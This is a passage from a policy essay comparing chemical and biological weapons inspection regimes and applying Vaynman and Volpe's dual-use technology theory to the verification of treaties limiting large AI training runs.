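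Governments have also found other ways to investigate. OPCW teams examined attacks in Syria without a challenge request, and in 2018 members voted to let the organization identify those responsible. Britain accuses Russian forces of using toxic chemicals on the battlefield in Ukraine and wants the OPCW to identify those responsible there too. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered in November 2026, called this the necessary next step. Inspecting a factory would do little to show who used a chemical at the front.

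Fear of failure and retaliation explains the known disputes better than deterrence does. The right to request an inspection may still discourage some states that nobody has accused, but there is no way to count them. An AI agreement might do better to make short-notice visits routine, as the missile treaties did with their yearly quotas, so that a visit that finds nothing causes little embarrassment.

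### American limits and the missing court

American law makes challenge inspections in the United States less certain than they would be under the convention alone. The law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the convention lets the president refuse any inspection that he decides could threaten national security, a right the convention does not give its members. It also forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis, so other governments would have to trust results from a laboratory on American soil.

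The owner of a private site can also delay a challenge inspection by refusing entry, because the US government must then obtain a criminal search warrant. Tucker notes that a site with three unwilling owners would need three warrants. The convention itself tells states to take account of their constitutional rules on searches, so this limit is easier to defend than the president's veto. Still, a judge might find that a foreign government's suspicion did not justify a warrant. Inspectors of privately owned data centres in California or Texas would face the same problem.

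Another member could take an American refusal to the International Court of Justice only if the United States agreed, because Article XIV of the convention, reprinted in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Settlement of Disputes*, requires mutual consent. The OPCW's governing bodies can request advisory opinions from the court, but these would not be binding. The article does not affect inspections or sanctions, so a government cannot delay a challenge inspection by starting a legal dispute. Negotiators gave inspectors a stronger right of entry on paper than nearly any other arms treaty does, but left governments to decide the consequences of a refusal.

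### Complaints about biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. It bans germs and toxins for hostile use but allows research on vaccines and protection. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can seek consultations under Article V and complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The Council can order an investigation, and members must cooperate with it, but any permanent member of the Council can veto the investigation.

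The Soviet Union showed the weakness of this arrangement almost at once by running a very large secret weapons programme while belonging to the convention. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States raised its suspicions directly with Moscow. A complaint to the Council would have met a Soviet veto. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

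In October 2022, Russia made the first complaint under Article VI, accusing the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Both denied it, and the United States said it had paid for improvements in public health and laboratory safety. Russia had earlier called for consultations under Article V, only the second time a member had formally used that procedure, according to *The International Settlement of Disputes in the Biological Weapons Convention*. Those consultations ended without agreement in September.

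Russia then asked the Security Council to set up a commission of all 15 Council members to investigate. The proposal needed nine votes and received two, from Russia and China. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and ten members abstained. Most governments thought Russia had little evidence, and UN officials said they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Even with nine votes, any of the three opponents could have vetoed the investigation. Under a similar procedure for AI, a state could get another state's training run investigated only if the accused state had few allies among the voting members and no veto.

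### The protocol that the United States rejected

Negotiators in Geneva began work on an inspection system for biological weapons in 1995. In the spring of 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text. Under it, states would have declared their biodefence programmes, their most secure laboratories and some production plants. A new organization would have made announced visits to declared sites, and a state could have requested an investigation of a suspected breach.

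The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text in July 2001. His government had three main objections. It thought the system would not catch cheats, because a small laboratory with ordinary equipment can grow dangerous germs. It also thought that visits to biodefence laboratories might reveal which attacks a country could not yet resist, and that visits to pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies might expose products worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

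There was good evidence for the first objection. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had far greater powers in Iraq than the protocol would have given anyone, yet Iraq did not admit to an offensive biological programme until 1995. Inspectors forced the admission by tracing imports. Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which is used to grow bacteria, while its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. The case could also encourage supporters of inspection, because suspicious purchases had revealed a programme that the inspectors had never seen.

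The second objection became easier to understand in September 2001, when *The New York Times* described secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ plant from equipment anyone could buy, to see whether a state or terrorist group could do the same. Officials said the projects were defensive. An inspector might have agreed, but they resembled the work of a weapons programme, and the government had good reason not to want them in an international declaration.

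European governments and many arms control specialists thought the United States was asking too much. They argued that the protocol would make cheating harder and riskier, even if it did not find every hidden laboratory, because a state that lied in its declarations would have to keep its story consistent through repeated visits. Managed access had already protected secrets in chemical plants, and trial visits to biological sites suggested that it could work there too. Some critics added that American negotiators had rejected the draft as weak after demanding many of the limits that weakened it.

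The supporters never had a good answer to the problem of quantity, though they were right that a check can be useful without being certain. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, but a few bacteria can multiply into a large stock within days. Inspectors therefore cannot check for biological weapons by measuring stocks and looking for missing material, as nuclear inspectors do. China, Iran and other countries objected to the draft, as the United States did, and several governments wanted Western countries to drop their controls on biological exports.

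The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate. In December 2022 its members created a working group to discuss ways to strengthen it, including verification, and told it to finish by the next review conference, due no later than 2027. The group, which decides by consensus, failed to agree on a package of more modest measures in December 2024. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work. Chemical weapons inspectors need new methods too. In its *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office asks members to update verification to account for new technology, including at a review conference in 2028.

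### A theory of dual-use technology

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so dual use alone cannot explain why states inspect chemical plants but not biological ones. Vaynman and Volpe consider two features of a technology. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones. If this is difficult, states need more inspection. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors of a widely used technology are more likely to see secrets unrelated to the agreement. The theory builds on the trade-off between detection and security that Vaynman had described with Coe.

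They studied 24 military technologies and divided some into periods, which gave them 29 cases.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited use** | Best prospects: 2 cases, including long-range rockets after 1970 | Intrusive inspections possible: 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology |
| **Widespread use** | Agreements with limited or no inspections: 16 cases, including warships and aircraft | "Dead zone": 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones since 2006 and biotechnology since 1953 |

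By their own assessment, 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. They found only one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has no inspections.

A technology's position on these scales can change, as it did for rockets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted extensive inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets had grown larger and stayed on open launch pads, while missiles had moved into silos. American analysts could tell them apart, and the United States stopped asking for inspections in the talks that produced the first limits on long-range missiles. Satellites had improved too, but Vaynman and Volpe point to intelligence reports that stressed the growing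 differences between the rockets.

Space technology developed in the opposite direction. Early satellites did a few specialized jobs, and in 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections there. A decade later, spacecraft that could repair satellites could also destroy them. When the two sides discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. It also feared that inspections would reveal too much about its other satellites, and the talks failed.

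The chemical and biological conventions are a harder test of the theory in *Dual Use Deception*. The paper gives modern chemical technology and biotechnology since 1953 the same scores. Military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish in both, the armed forces make little use of either, and the civilian economy uses both heavily. Yet the paper places chemistry among the technologies that allow intrusive inspections and biology in the dead zone. If limited military use is enough to permit inspections, the theory should have predicted better prospects for the biological protocol. Heavy civilian use does not seem enough to prevent inspections either, since the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for them.

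This does not refute the theory, because Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome. Two simple grades may also obscure an important difference, since a factory making tonnes of nerve agent is easier to find than a flask of bacteria. Politics mattered as well. Governments completed the chemical convention just after the Cold War, with help from industry, while the biological draft reached a new American administration that was sceptical of treaties. The two cases therefore support using the theory's two questions more than they support its claim to sort technologies into those that states can inspect and those they cannot.

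### Where AI training belongs

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. A military system and a civilian one may look identical until someone examines their code, and states will not want to show code that could reveal how their other systems work. They conclude that efforts to control AI face "insurmountable challenges".

Their data support this only indirectly. They excluded components such as microprocessors, technologies that only improve other weapons, and methods of production. They argue that including these would have made the theory look stronger, since most are widespread, hard to distinguish, and not covered by any arms agreement. But AI chips and training runs resemble what they excluded, so their forecast for AI goes beyond the cases they tested.

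It also depends on what a treaty asks inspectors to distinguish. Under the treaty between A and B, A needs to know only whether a large training run took place, not whether the model is for an air force or a bank. Vaynman and Volpe use four features to judge how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and these features give different results for the two questions.

| Feature | Military or civilian model? | Large training run or other computing? |
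|---|---|---|
| Physical characteristics | The same chips and buildings | The same chips, but a large run occupies tens of thousands for months |
| Development | The same methods for most of the training | Much heavier traffic between chips |
| Deployment | Anyone with the weights can use them elsewhere | Often at large dedicated sites, though a developer can split the work |
| Speed of conversion | Possibly days of further training | Very fast, unless the site's connections prevent it |

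AI scores low on every feature in the table's second column. The third column is more encouraging, though B could still disguise a training run or split it across several sites. If military training were exempt, inspectors would again face the harder question of what a model was for.

On the second scale, AI as a whole is widespread, since offices, factories and armies all use it, and it will probably spread further. But very large training runs are still specialized. At $30,000 each, the 20,000 chips in B's data centre would cost $600 million, which few companies can afford. If B did all its large runs at separate sites that handled no military work or customers' data, inspectors would see much less that was irrelevant to the treaty. Training would then be more like nuclear technology, which Vaynman and Volpe consider easier to inspect partly because states keep it apart from other activities.

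That separation would be expensive and might not last. If the computation needed for training fell by two-thirds a year, as in the earlier examples, then after two years B could train an equally capable model in the same time with about $67 million worth of the same chips. More companies could afford this, and inspectors would have to enter more buildings that were also used for other business. Even at a separate site, inspectors might learn training methods that B also used for military models.

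A duty to give notice of the largest training runs is therefore closer to the chemical case for now, because it concerns a large industrial activity. A promise never to create a model with a dangerous ability is closer to the biological case. Someone can copy the weights as easily as a laboratory can grow bacteria from a sample, and a small team may be able to turn a permitted model into a forbidden one.

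For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting what states do with them instead of what they develop or own. Governments took this approach in 1925, when the Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their production. States could likewise promise not to use AI agents to attack each other's hospitals or power networks, and victims would usually notice a breach. Vaynman and Volpe accept that states could respond only after the damage was done. Responding late might be tolerable if engineers can repair the power network, but it would be little use against a model whose developers had lost control of it.
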